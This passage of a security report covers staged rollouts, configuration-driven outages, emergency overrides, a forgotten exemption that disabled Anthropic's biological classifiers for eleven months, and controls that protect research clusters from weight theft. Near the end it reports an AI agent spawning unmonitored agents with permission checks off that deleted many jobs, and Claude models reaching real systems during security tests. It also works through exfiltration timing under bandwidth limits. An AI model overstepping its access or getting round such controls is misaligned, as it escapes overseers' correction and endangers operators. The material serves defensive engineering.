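*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) attributes at least 58 percent of outages in Google's cluster networks since 2018 to management operations. This count is stricter than the older one because it includes only outages that an operation caused. The paper also explains why Google found gradual rollout insufficient by itself. Some faults appear only in late stages, and others weaken the network slightly at each stage, so no single stage looks bad enough to stop the rollout.

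Google's solution is CAPA, a layer of software that all changes to these networks have to pass through. CAPA usually requires an operation to move traffic off a piece of equipment before changing it, and permits this only if the remaining equipment has enough capacity. Most parts of the network have four independent sections and need three, so one can be out of service. If a section has already failed, the next operation has to wait. This protects the network even when nobody has recognized the fault, because each broken section uses up the spare capacity that further changes need.

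In one near miss, a bug altered the planned design of every cluster network at once, and automated programs began requesting a huge number of changes to make the real networks match it. CAPA allowed only a few changes at a time, on equipment that carried no traffic, and warned engineers about the growing queue.

The next table shows outages that management operations caused, adjusted for the size of the network and scaled so that 2018 equals 1. An outage counts if a cluster network loses at least five percent of test packets for at least five minutes.

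| Year | Incidents | Total duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 2.36 | 5.96 |
| 2020 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2021 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2022 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

By 2022, incidents had fallen by 73 percent and their total duration by 82 percent. Liu and colleagues concede that this doesn't establish causality, but credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was Google's main investment in reliability. That seems plausible, but Google added CAPA's features over several years, a single outage in 2019 accounts for 73 percent of the total duration, and the number of incidents barely changed after 2020. In a review of past outages, the researchers judged that at least one of CAPA's mechanisms had helped or would have helped with 84 percent of them, though such judgments are easier to make once the cause is known.

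The Gandalf figures are also old, mostly describing 2018, but few companies have published anything as specific. For updates to the machines that run customers' software, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early over about eight months. Its precision was 92.4 percent, meaning that about one alert in 13 was false. Li and colleagues also report 100 percent recall, meaning that Gandalf caught every real problem, but they base this on the absence of any high-impact outage from a bad rollout, so a smaller fault that slipped through would not lower the figure. Of the rollouts that Gandalf blocked, it stopped 99.2 percent before production, but this figure also leaves out any problems it missed.

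The reported recall of 99.8 percent for the services that manage the cloud doesn't match the underlying counts. Gandalf raised 39 alerts, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of about 95 percent by the usual definition. The higher figure may come from dividing the two misses by all 1,200 or so deployments, most of which had nothing wrong with them. A recall of 95 percent is still impressive, but about one bad rollout in 20 got past the last safeguard.

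At Meta, 5.4 percent of deployments failed, mostly in early stages with little or no effect on production. Developers later reversed or repaired 0.92 percent of the deployments that finished. Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, reported more than 100,000 deployments a week. If the same rates applied then, around 5,400 a week would have failed, and developers would have corrected about 870 of the rest by hand. The early stages therefore stopped most of the bad deployments that anyone noticed, though, as with Gandalf, nobody can count the faults that went unnoticed.

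All these figures come from studies that the companies' employees wrote or co-wrote. None of the studies specifically covered serving large language models or tested whether a staged rollout would stop deliberate sabotage.

### Two outages at OpenAI

In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, described earlier, a new measurement service overloaded the software that controls its clusters. Releasing the service to one machine first would probably not have revealed the problem, because the overload came from all the machines in a cluster together. A small test cluster is also nearly useless for finding such a fault, because the load grows with the number of machines. If the work per request also grows in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster with 100 times as many machines has 10,000 times the load.

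OpenAI should have caught the problem at the first large production cluster. Customers were affected 25 minutes after the rollout began, so waiting an hour there would probably have been enough. But the pipeline reached every cluster within 29 minutes, while stored network addresses were still hiding the damage. OpenAI could also have monitored the load on the controlling software instead of waiting for errors in the services that depend on it.

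The outage of 10 June 2025 was simpler. According to OpenAI's incident report, a routine operating system update cut many servers with GPUs, the graphics chips that run the models, off the network. The remaining servers couldn't handle all the requests. Unlike a subtle fault, this one should be obvious when an update first goes to only a few machines. The update must therefore have either skipped that stage or continued after the first servers dropped off the network.

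Two mistakes make this kind of failure more likely. First, companies sometimes treat operating-system updates as maintenance and let machines install them automatically, outside the careful process they use for their own code. AWS releases these updates through a pipeline with the same waits and automatic rollback as any other change. Second, an alarm that counts only reported errors will miss a disconnected server, which reports none. A pipeline should therefore treat missing measurements as a failure. AWS, for example, rolls back a change if the number of requests suddenly drops to zero.

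Missing measurements have hidden a problem at Google too. In an incident that Liu and colleagues describe, an automated process mistakenly removed many working network switches. The monitoring system detected no lost packets because the programs that sent the test packets had been running behind those switches.

### Three faults that made Claude worse

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem explains how three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September of that year without crashing the service.

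The first was the routing fault mentioned earlier, which sent short requests to long-prompt servers. From 5 August it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. A quality test of the model alone could not have found the fault, because the model was fine. The usual alarms had little to detect, because the long-prompt servers returned answers without errors. A count of short requests arriving at those servers should have caught the problem in the first wave of the 29 August change.

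The second fault came from a configuration mistake on 25 August that affected servers with Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic should have caught this on the first small group of servers, since a program can easily check whether an English answer changes script, but its release process had no such test. Anthropic added one afterwards.

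The third was the compiler fault mentioned earlier, which sometimes excluded the most probable token. It depended on the exact configuration, so it could disappear when engineers changed something unrelated while investigating it. The test environment was the right place to find it, because engineers can run the same prompts through the old and new versions there and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token, using the same configurations as production. A missing top choice would be much easier to see in those probabilities than in the finished answers.

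The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so Anthropic at first couldn't connect users' complaints with a particular change. Its privacy rules made this harder by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations. Those limits are worth keeping, but a company that has them needs better automatic tests to compensate. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which would address the routing fault in particular.

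### Measuring a small drop in quality

Crashes are easy to count. If one request in 10,000 normally fails and one in 100 fails with a new version, there should be about ten failures in a stage of 1,000 requests instead of almost none. Judging the quality of answers takes far more data, because even a good version gives some bad answers and the difference between versions may be slight.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are unsatisfactory and a faulty version raises this to 10.5 percent. A company needs to grade about 58,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. People can't grade that many for every release. Another model can, but it may overlook the same mistakes, or its grading may change when the company updates it. User complaints are free, but they arrive late and depend on what users happen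 to notice.

Developers can compare two versions using fewer responses if they give both the same prompts, because much of the variation in the results comes from how hard the prompts are. An even better method is to look for traces a fault would leave, such as characters from the wrong alphabet or altered token probabilities. A change meant only to make the serving software faster should leave those probabilities almost the same, so a large shift is a good reason to stop the release. This test doesn't work for a new model, because its answers are supposed to be different.

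Safety classifiers also need a test of this kind, since a broken one can fail to trigger the standard alarm. At each stage, the pipeline could send the classifier a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests and confirm that it still blocks only the harmful ones.

### Training jobs

Staged rollout works only if machines can run different versions for a while. A large training job is a single calculation spread across thousands of chips, which repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another. If ten machines run new software, they may be unable to communicate with the rest, or they may calculate slightly different numbers and affect the whole model.

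Meta has a milder form of this problem when it serves models too large for one machine. It splits each model across several machines, which have to run the same version for their partial results to fit together. But Meta has many copies of each part, so it can update five percent of the copies of every part at the same time, send them five percent of the traffic, and then continue with ten percent. A training job usually has no second copy that could stay on the old version.

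To update the software for a large training job, engineers normally have to save the job's progress, stop it, update all the machines and start it again. They can try the update on a smaller job first, but that may not reveal a fault that depends on size. One such fault did not appear on OpenAI's test cluster. The best protection is probably to keep the saved progress and the old software until the new version has run at full size for a while. If the results look wrong, the company can go back to them and lose some hours of computing instead of the whole run.

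### Urgent security fixes

When attackers already know about a flaw, every hour of bake time leaves machines still waiting for the fix exposed. In early 2018, Microsoft quickly updated the operating systems of millions of Azure machines to protect them against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that could let a program read data it had no right to see. For this rollout, Microsoft set Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to check them all.

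AWS can also speed up an urgent change. Some of its most experienced engineers first review the code and whether the change needs to be rushed. The change then goes through the usual stages with shorter waits, while engineers hold back other changes and watch the rollout themselves. The company called such cases extremely rare.

Since most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour, a fast rollout that waits an hour after updating the first machines would keep much of the protection of a slower one. It would do little about slow faults, such as memory leaks, but those usually leave time for a rollback or a second fix. An AI developer can set up this faster route in advance and occasionally use it for an ordinary change, so engineers know it works.

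Slow releases can also cause outages. Facebook had a widely publicized outage in 2014 because of a bug that an engineer had fixed in the code repository two months earlier. Nobody had released a new version since then, so production was still running the old one. Meta now reminds a service's owners if they haven't updated it for 30 or 42 days, depending on its traffic, and tells their managers after 63 days.

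## Changes that skip the normal path

Review, the deployment check and staged rollout protect production only from the changes that go through them. Some changes take another route, often for a good reason. Companies may send out settings and data files faster than code because they need to block an attack within minutes. Engineers use emergency overrides when the normal path is too slow or has broken down. A team may also have an exemption that made sense when a manager granted it but that nobody has looked at since.

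### Configuration as a change

A program's behavior depends on the data it reads as well as on its code. For example, an inference engine might read a setting that determines which requests go to a safety classifier. An engineer who edits that setting can disable the classifier without changing the program, so the program's hash, signature and provenance remain valid. At an AI developer, system prompts, routing tables, classifier thresholds, usage limits and lists of exempt customers can have effects this large, as the unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions showed.

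Companies give such data a faster route because security rules may have to change within minutes, and because programs generate many of the files, so there is no author whose work a colleague could review. Engineers also tend to think of data as harmless because machines don't execute it, but four large outages began with data that everyone involved probably thought was harmless.

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small data files describing suspicious behavior to look for. On 19 July 2024 it sent a file with a rule that compared 21 values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the company's automatic validator approved the file because it was built to assume the program would supply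 21 values. The mismatch had gone unnoticed for months because earlier rules accepted anything in the last position. Cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program, but that option didn't apply to data files.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each customer request is authorized and within its usage limits. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new type of limit to the program and released the code region by region. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed around the world.

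Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives traffic for websites and passes it on. It released customers' settings in stages, with a health check after each. On 29 October 2025, two versions of Microsoft's management software processed a series of valid customer changes and produced data that the servers couldn't handle. The servers crashed after a delay, by which time the settings had passed every health check. The system had also saved them as the "last known good" version, which it would use for a rollback.

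Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made a query return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. The program that read the file had room for 200 entries and stopped with an error when there were more. The system created a new file every five minutes, sometimes from a part of the database that engineers had not yet changed, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

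| Outage | What the company pushed | How fast it spread | Which check was absent or failed | How long recovery took | What the company changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rules for Windows computers | To about 8.5 million computers within 78 minutes | The validator had a fault, and data files had no staged rollout | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; ten days until about 99% of computers were back | Staged rollout of data files, a check for missing values, more control for customers |
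| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A usage policy with blank fields | To all regions within seconds | No handling of blank fields, new code switched on by default, no gradual spread of data | About 40 minutes in most regions, nearly three hours in the worst; some products took longer | Gradual spread of global data, new code switched off by default, requests allowed if the check fails |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Data generated from customers' settings | Worldwide within minutes | Health checks ended before the delayed crash | More than eight hours | Settings fully processed before a health check, longer waits, faster recovery |
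| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file for recognizing automated visitors | Across the network, with a new file every five minutes | No size check on a file from Cloudflare's own systems | About three hours for most traffic, almost six in full | Checks on its own files as strict as on customers' data, more off switches |

Each company already had a careful release process for code, and in three of the four cases the harmful data bypassed it. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to one percent of those 8.5 million computers and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious incident, but technicians could have repaired most of the machines within a day or two.

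Azure's staged rollout didn't help because the wait after each stage was shorter than the time the fault took to appear. A company can't know that time in advance, but it can look up how long its past configuration faults took to appear and make the early waits at least that long.

Recovery took much longer when the failed machines could no longer receive a correction. Google's engineers had built an off switch into the new code, so they could disable it remotely within 40 minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often kept crashing at startup, before they could download anything. Someone had to go to many of them, start them in a special mode and delete the file. An AI developer should therefore check that a server can still start and accept a new settings file after reading a bad one.

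### What a program should do with bad data

The programs at Cloudflare and Google could have rejected the new data and kept using the old. This is the right behavior for most settings, because settings from an hour ago are nearly always good enough. The program also has to raise an alarm, or it may run on old settings for months.

Deciding what should happen when a component fails completely is harder. Google decided that Service Control should let requests through if its checks don't work, which engineers call failing open. This is reasonable for a usage limit, since the worst result is that some customers get more than they paid for. But if a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons fails open, the service appears to work normally without that protection. Such a classifier should fail closed, so the model refuses requests the classifier can't examine, even though customers will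 see an outage.

A company has to decide separately for each component whether it should fail open or closed, and write that decision down. Otherwise an engineer who has just been through an outage may make everything fail open, including the safeguards.

### Whether Cloudflare made its repairs

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first. It was gradually releasing a change to protect customers against a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't work with the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an old bug, which for about 25 minutes broke about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Cloudflare was already reviewing the settings system because of the November outage, but hadn't yet changed it.

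The engineers were using an off switch, and one of the promises from November was to add more of them. Using an off switch is still a change to production. If it acts everywhere at once and nobody has tested it in that exact situation, it can do as much damage as the fault it is meant to stop.

Two weeks later Cloudflare announced a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over other work. The company committed to releasing settings in the same gradual, monitored way as programs, to reviewing how each component behaves when it receives bad data, and to fixing its emergency access. It set a deadline of the end of March 2026.

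On 20 February 2026, before the deadline, Cloudflare had a third outage. An automated task was supposed to find internet address ranges that customers wanted removed. It sent its query with an empty value, so the server returned every range and the task began to remove them all. About 1,100 ranges disappeared from the internet before an engineer stopped the task, and full recovery took about seven hours. Cloudflare was introducing the task as part of the repair program, to replace a risky manual process. The safer release system for this kind of data was not yet in use.

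So the repairs were unfinished in February. The deadline has since passed, but an announcement that the work is complete would be weak evidence by itself. Cloudflare's customers would learn more from a count of the systems that can still change the whole network within seconds, or from an example of a bad setting that a staged rollout stopped.

### Google's emergency override

During an outage, engineers may need to run code that nobody has reviewed or that the official build system didn't produce. At Google, a developer can do this by adding an emergency flag to the deployment request to skip the normal check. Developers can also use the flag if the check itself breaks and would otherwise block every deployment, including the one that fixes it.

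The developer must give a written justification. The system then logs the job details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service identity. Google describes the procedure as a last resort.

The snapshot matters because code written in a hurry may never reach the repository. The two notices go to the service's owners, who know whether there really is an outage, and to the security team, which can spot a dishonest owner.

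However, the program can start before anyone reads either notice. Google's description mentions a justification but not a second person's approval. An attacker who has taken over an on-call engineer's account could write "restoring service after failed update" and have the program running within minutes. Requiring a second approval would make this harder but add some delay. For ordinary services, the delay may outweigh the benefit, but a company can reasonably require a second approval for a service identity that can read model weights, because it can always have two engineers on call.

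The override should also expire automatically. At Google, a program started under the flag can keep running until its owners act on the notice from the daily check. A stricter design would give the program an identity that expires after, say, 24 hours. The engineers would then have to put the same fix through review and the official build, or request another exception.

Engineers may also be tempted to bypass a control while cleaning up after an incident. Azure Front Door had a smaller outage on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the large one. According to Microsoft, its protection system had stopped some faulty settings at an early stage, but engineers then bypassed that system while cleaning up the settings by hand, and the faulty data spread. There was time to use the normal path, since nobody was under attack and most customers were unaffected until the bypass.

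### When engineers cannot get in

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours, and the Meta engineers who could have repaired them lost access to their tools.

Santosh Janardhan, who ran Meta's infrastructure, explained the outage the next day. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the network that connects Meta's data centers. The command disconnected all of them instead. Meta's tool for checking such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug let it through.

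The failure then spread to the company's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. These servers were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centers, so that other sites could take over when one lost its connection. This time every site had lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew and the rest of the world could no longer find Facebook.

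Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the network, and many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate depended on the same DNS servers, so Meta had to send people to the buildings. The buildings are hard to enter, and Meta had designed the equipment inside to be difficult to change even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to activate the secure procedures for working on it.

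Janardhan defended this design, arguing that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He may be right about the buildings and the equipment, because an easier way in would be available to intruders every day. But his argument doesn't justify an emergency route that depends on the system it has to repair, since that dependence gives no protection against intruders.

Meta regularly rehearses large failures by taking a service, a data center or a whole region offline. Janardhan credited these drills with helping engineers bring services back gradually, without overloading the electrical systems. But Meta had never rehearsed losing the entire network that connects its data centers. Drills usually test failures that someone has already imagined, so a company should sometimes ask engineers from another team to design them.

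Cloudflare and OpenAI have had problems similar to Meta's. Cloudflare wrote that its security systems kept employees from reaching tools they needed during its two outages in late 2025, and that some internal tools failed because they relied on Cloudflare's network. OpenAI's engineers were locked out of their clusters in December 2024, and the company then promised them an emergency way in.

An emergency route therefore has to work without the systems it repairs and be at least as hard to misuse as the normal route. Google's security handbook recommends limiting the emergency route to the engineers responsible for keeping a service running. It also suggests "panic rooms", locations with extra physical security where the route works, and calls for close monitoring and regular tests. A smaller company could keep two hardware keys in separate safes, require both to log in to the emergency account,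 and send an alert to several people's phones whenever someone does.

A rehearsal should test whether an engineer can log in when the identity system is down, reach the machine when the main network is down, read the instructions when the internal website is down, and talk to colleagues when the chat system is down. Engineers at AI developers increasingly rely on their company's own model to write and debug code, so the rehearsal should also test whether they can repair the model-serving system while the model is unavailable.

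### Eleven months without the biological safeguards

An exception may go unnoticed, unlike configuration faults and emergencies, which usually attract attention quickly. The clearest public example comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of the dangers of its models.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Contractors use the platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, and the vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

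The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. Normally, a company that relaxes a safeguard for some users can still see what they do and step in. Here, the requests that should have raised an alarm were recorded only in the raw transcripts, which nobody had a reason to search.

Anthropic had legitimate reasons to exempt some users from the classifiers. Researchers who defend against disease need access to models whose output the classifiers don't restrict, as do people who test the models. In May 2025, Anthropic said publicly that it gave some users this access. It had said in October 2024 that it planned to vet partners before adjusting the safeguards for them. To compensate for the missing protection, it would examine how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the intended use was.

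On the feedback platforms, the exemption applied without that vetting. Outside vendors had recruited and screened the contractors. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors couldn't have stopped even a low-level malicious actor. The Next Web adds that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

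The flag was an exception for one group of people that ended up covering a much larger group. The controls described so far would not easily have caught this, because the program was genuine, the flag worked as designed, and no error rate rose. A reviewer who saw the flag in a settings file could have spotted the problem only by knowing who used the platform and what the flag did to the logs.

### What Anthropic's review found

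Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model marked as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Employees read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could serve either good or bad purposes.

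Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the reasoning, someone would need sustained help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. That seems plausible, and 62 unexplained transcripts is a small number when there are 133 million exchanges to search.

One of the review's two weak points, though, is the red-teaming transcripts. A malicious contractor in a red-teaming job could have asked dangerous questions as part of the work, and the transcripts would have gone into the group of 378, of which employees read only 30. If 19 of the 378 had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 20 percent of the time. Reading more transcripts might not settle whether a contractor was malicious either, because red-teamers imitate attackers.

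The other weak point is that many short conversations can add up to sustained help. The same Anthropic report makes this argument when it explains why the company wants to keep customers' data for 30 days. Some harmful projects are recognizable only when someone examines many requests together, because each request looks innocent by itself. A review that judges transcripts one at a time could miss a patient contractor who asked one modest question a day, so the result is weaker evidence against careful misuse than against obvious misuse, where it is good evidence.

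Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the transcripts. A company that deletes conversations immediately, as some business customers demand, would have had nothing to search after finding such a gap.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps like this one that it does not know about. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, although the gap was open at the time. Anthropic has since corrected that report's rating of the risk from very low to low. The February rating rested on the assumption that the safeguards ran wherever they were supposed to, which nobody had tested on this platform.

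The blogger thezvi (2026) makes a similar point in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that the person had bypassed them rather than fooled them with clever wording. Companies' tests of how well their classifiers resist such wording cover only traffic that reaches the classifiers, so they can't measure how much traffic bypasses them.

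According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such disclosures doesn't mean that competitors have no such gaps.

### How the gap could have come to light sooner

Anthropic could have found the problem within weeks by counting flags separately for each platform and setting an alarm for any platform with none. The later review flagged 1,197 transcripts in about eleven months, or roughly 110 a month. A live classifier would have flagged a somewhat different number, but it couldn't plausibly have been zero, because red-teamers were working on the platform.

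Test requests like those suggested earlier for staged rollouts would also have caught the problem, but only if they were sent through the same kinds of accounts and platforms that real users have. A program can send a harmful request through each route to the model and confirm that either the classifier blocks it or an approved exemption applies. A test sent directly to the classifier would have passed throughout the eleven months, because the classifier itself was working.

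Two other cases in the same report followed a similar pattern. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed old instructions that nobody had revisited and started more agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring covered none of these agents. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

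In the second case, thezvi reports that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had the wrong settings and removed none of them for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Placing a few marked test documents in the data and checking whether the filters removed them could have revealed the error.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable models as agents. It says it is still building controls that prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These would go further than correcting one old instruction, because they should also catch exceptions that nobody has found yet.

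### A procedure for settings, overrides and exceptions

A company can start by listing every file, database table and control panel that can change how production behaves without a new build. For each one, it should find out who can make changes there, whether a second person has to approve them, and how quickly they reach all machines. Those whose changes reach every machine within seconds should have the highest priority.

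These settings should go through the same steps as code. An engineer proposes the change in a reviewed file, an automatic check tests it with the version of the program running in production, and the pipeline releases it in stages. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to define all new production infrastructure in such files and have its security team review changes to them. When a program generates the data, as at Cloudflare, nobody can review each file. The company can instead review the program and reject any file that is empty, much larger than the last one, or different in structure.

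Some settings, such as rules that block an ongoing attack, can't wait for days. Like urgent security fixes, they can go through the usual stages with shorter waits, which for these settings should be minutes. The company should write down which settings qualify for this faster schedule, or engineers will soon use it for changes that could wait.

Every exception needs a record that a stranger could understand. For the feedback platforms, it might have looked like this:

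| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What is switched off | Blocking by the biological classifier |
| Who is covered | 40 named employees on the safety testing team |
| Why | They test how the model answers without protection |
| What compensates | Individual vetting; all flags logged and read weekly |
| Owner | Head of the testing team |
| Expires | 90 days after approval |

The example is invented, but an honest version would have made the problem hard to overlook, because someone would have had to write "about 50,000 contractors" in the second row and explain what compensated for the missing protection. The software should enforce the list of people and the date, so that the classifier turns back on automatically when the exception expires or when someone outside the list connects. The owner should get a warning a week or two before the exception expires, because a safeguard that suddenly interrupts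 legitimate work gives people a reason to ask for permanent exceptions.

When an owner leaves or changes jobs, the exception should pass to a named successor or end. Renewal should require a new reason and a check of how often people used the exception. Google tracks how well its services meet their deployment policies and publishes the results inside the company, which makes it harder for a forgotten exception to stay in place.

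The system should log a classifier's verdicts even when blocking is turned off. The classifier can write each verdict to a log before it checks the setting that determines whether to block the request, so an exemption changes only the blocking step. A different team should control the log, so that someone who can switch off a safeguard can't also remove the evidence. If privacy rules forbid storing the conversation, the system can still count how many requests it examined and how many it flagged. An alarm should go off if either number drops to zero.

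Engineers should rehearse emergency overrides at least a few times a year, in production and not only in a test environment. Each time, someone should check that the notice arrives, that the log contains the right code and that the access ends on time. Without rehearsal, engineers will have to learn the override during an outage, when mistakes do the most damage. After every real use, someone who was not involved should compare the justification with what the engineer did.

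Finally, the company should count overrides by team and by reason. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a month and ten use the override. The security team can read all ten justifications carefully. If the number rises to 200, nobody will read them with the same care, and an attacker's request will look like all the others. A rise like that usually means the normal path has become too slow or unreliable for ordinary work, so the company should fix that path before restricting the override.

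## Research and training clusters

Expiry dates and named owners can keep most exceptions small, but research is a large exception that an AI developer can't simply close. Researchers change their code many times a day, often run it without anyone else's approval, and may run it on machines that hold model weights.

Google says a few kinds of work don't lend themselves well to human review before deployment, and gives "iterative development of machine learning code" and high-frequency data analysis as examples. It says alternative controls compensate for the missing review but doesn't name them. A company that wants to copy the exemption has to work out the controls itself, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 publications are more useful for that than Google's description.

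### Why review suits experiments badly

Suppose a researcher tries six variants of a training method, one after another, because each result suggests what to try next. If each variant takes an hour to run, the series takes six hours. If each also has to wait four hours for a reviewer, the series takes 30 hours. The reviewer would have little to check, since a variant may differ from the last by a single number, and nobody can tell whether the new number is better without running the variant.

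Skipping review is reasonable where honest mistakes are concerned, because a failed experiment usually wastes some computing time and never reaches a customer. The risk from theft is much greater, because a training or evaluation job, like the serving program, may have the model weights in memory. A researcher's code can then reach them without a two-party request, and a line that copies the weights elsewhere can look much like the line that saves the job's progress.

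Sometimes no person has read the code, because a model wrote it during a training task or a test. Models used in research also tend to run with fewer safeguards. For example, OpenAI turns off its safety classifiers when it tests models' hacking ability, since the results would otherwise understate what the models can do.

Google relaxes its deployment check for jobs that can't reach sensitive data. An AI developer could likewise leave experiments on small models and public data almost unrestricted, and apply strict rules to any job that can read the weights of its best models. It could still require that the code for every experiment be traceable to its source, as some of Google's looser policies do. This requirement doesn't make researchers wait, and it lets the company find out later what ran.

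### What can take the place of review

Each control in the table does part of the work that review and the deployment check do for customer-facing services.

| Control | What it replaces | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | The rule that only approved code runs near customers' data | Anything the environments share, such as a login system |
| Isolation of untrusted workloads | A reviewer's judgment that a program is safe to run | A flaw in the isolating software |
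| Outbound traffic blocked by default | A reviewer's search for code that sends data out | Approved destinations, and internal services that can reach the internet |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | A second person's approval of each large transfer | Small secrets, such as passwords |
| Review of shared infrastructure | Review of each experiment | Harm that stays inside one experiment |

When the environments are separate, research has its own network, accounts and storage. A successful research idea enters production only through the normal change process, which includes review and an official build.

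Isolation matters most when a program might be hostile. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can expose all of them. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker has less shared software to exploit. OpenAI used to give each research job its own container and now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code written by models. Its rules also cover software that only processes a model's output, such as a grading program, because a malicious output could take over that software.

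When a cluster blocks outbound traffic by default, its jobs can reach only approved outside addresses. Anthropic set up its computing clusters this way as part of the security effort it began in April 2026. But researchers need outside packages and data, so companies often run an internal copy of the public package registries. If the server that supplies these packages to jobs can also fetch from the internet, it may give a blocked job an indirect way out. A safer design uses a separate machine to fetch and check packages on a schedule, so the server that jobs connect to needs no internet access.

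Someone also has to test that the block works. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner ran the test environment and had mistakenly left internet access open, although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It now asks partners to check that configuration before every evaluation and to allow only one outside connection, to the model itself. A company can automate part of this checking with a small job that regularly tries to reach an outside address and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

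### How much a bandwidth limit helps

The protection from a bandwidth limit like Anthropic's depends on how low the limit is. A model of one terabyte contains eight trillion bits, so copying it out would take:

- At 10 gigabits per second: about 13 minutes
- At 100 megabits per second: about 22 hours
- At 10 megabits per second: about nine days

The limit has to apply to the whole cluster. If each of 1,000 machines may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, and stealing the weights again takes 13 minutes instead of nine days. A thief might also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to four would reduce nine days to a little over two, but would somewhat lower the model's quality.

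OpenAI lists "volumetric detection" among its protections for approved connections, which presumably means an alarm for unusual amounts of data. Such an alarm works best with a limit on transfer speed, because otherwise a thief could finish before anyone had read the alert. If the security team needs a day to investigate and cut a connection, the limit should be low enough that the theft would take several days.

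Researchers have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for example to another data center. The company can give those transfers a separate route that requires two people's approval, instead of raising the general limit. No practical limit will stop the theft of an access key, because a key is only a few dozen characters long.

### Reviewing the infrastructure that experiments share

An experiment in a well-built sandbox can do little damage to anything else. Changes to the sandbox, the network rules or the package server affect every experiment, but they are much less frequent. If a company runs 2,000 experiments a day and makes 20 changes to the shared infrastructure, a second person can realistically review those 20 changes. OpenAI's 2024 rule requires several people to approve changes to its research infrastructure. Anthropic runs an automated review of infrastructure changes before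 they merge.

Reviewing changes one at a time can miss a gap that several create together. OpenAI warns that accidental gaps often come from a combination of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from a change to a system that doesn't seem to matter for security. The company is developing tools that regularly use its own models to attack its research environments and test whether the boundaries still hold. A simpler version would rerun a fixed set of escape tests after every infrastructure change.

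### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

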